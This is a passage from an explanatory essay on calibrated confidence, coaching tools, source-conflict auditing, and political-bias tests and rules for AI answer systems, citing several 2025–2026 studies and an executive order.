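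Stated confidence is useful only if it is accurate. Researchers can check this on questions with known answers using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people scored 0.231 after a debate, slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, which is worse. These scores are for people's confidence, not a model's, but they show how easily a persuasive one-sided case can produce misplaced certainty. Researchers can't run this check on the part of the homework question that depends on values, such as how much family time is worth.

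### Tools that leave the judgment to the reader

Some designers would prefer the system not to give a verdict. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that coaches people to evaluate sources instead of answering their questions. They randomly assigned 261 people to use ordinary search results, the same results with an AI overview on top, or the overview plus the coach. Each person then answered one medical question, such as whether traction helps low back pain. The researchers made the overview give the wrong answer whenever someone searched for the medical question directly.

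With ordinary search results, 65.9% of people answered correctly. With the wrong overview, only 43.2% did, and adding the coach raised this to 52.2%. Because the remaining gap was not statistically significant under its strict threshold, the paper concludes that the coach restored performance to the level of ordinary search. But a gap of nearly 14 points is hardly evidence of equal performance, and the coach's improvement over the overview alone could also be due to chance.

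People spent about three minutes talking to the coach, usually before they searched, and only 42% of them opened a search result, compared with 64% of those who had the overview alone and 85% of those with ordinary results. This probably made them less accurate, since people who opened a result were right more often (62% against 40%), though careful people may be more likely both to open results and to be right. Some users wanted an answer instead (one complained, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you"), while others said that the coach made them think.

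A less demanding way to help readers is to tell them who is behind a source. Suppose an answer about homework repeats a tutoring company's claim that schools set too little of it. The citation may support the sentence perfectly, but a reader would want to know what the company sells. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, set out four questions for finding such omissions. Does the source have a relationship to the subject ($I$)? Does the answer adopt the source's claim ($A$)? Does the relationship affect how a reader should interpret the claim ($M$)? Does the answer disclose it ($D$)? With 1 for yes and 0 for no, an omission is

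$$R = I \times A \times M \times (1 - D)$$

which equals 1 only when the first three answers are yes and the last is no. If any answer is unknown, the result is "unresolved", so a lack of evidence about a source never counts as proof of its independence.

So far this is a specification, not a working detector. The software handled all 81 combinations of yes, no and unknown correctly, but the researchers supplied the answers themselves. The hard part is finding out who funds a website and whether that funding matters. The researchers have not yet tested whether a model can do this or whether disclosure helps readers.

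### Neutrality tests and rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish tests of political bias. OpenAI's test uses open-ended questions meant to resemble real conversations, but it doesn't cover answers that ChatGPT writes after searching the web. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* explains that OpenAI left out web search because it involves separate systems for retrieving and selecting sources. That is a fair reason to test search separately, but the test misses the stage at which much of the slant in a browsing model's answer can arise. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, OpenAI ran the test itself, without outside review, and all the prompts were in American English and about American issues.

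Anthropic's test detects when a model writes a good essay for one party but refuses to write one for the other, but its score doesn't depend on which sources the model reads. A suitable test for browsing models would send paired questions to the live product several times each, then compare the answers and the pages the product opened and cited.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, also includes goals for neutrality, and Anthropic publishes the standing instructions on even-handedness that it gives Claude. Such instructions can change how people see a model. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall and two coauthors made many models seem more neutral and more trustworthy with a small change to the prompt. But these were readers' impressions, and readers can't tell from those what a model left out.

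Governments have also begun to set rules. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that directed US agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order does not apply to the products that the public uses. Its definition of truth-seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which is closer to requiring models to state their confidence than to requiring them to give both sides equal time.
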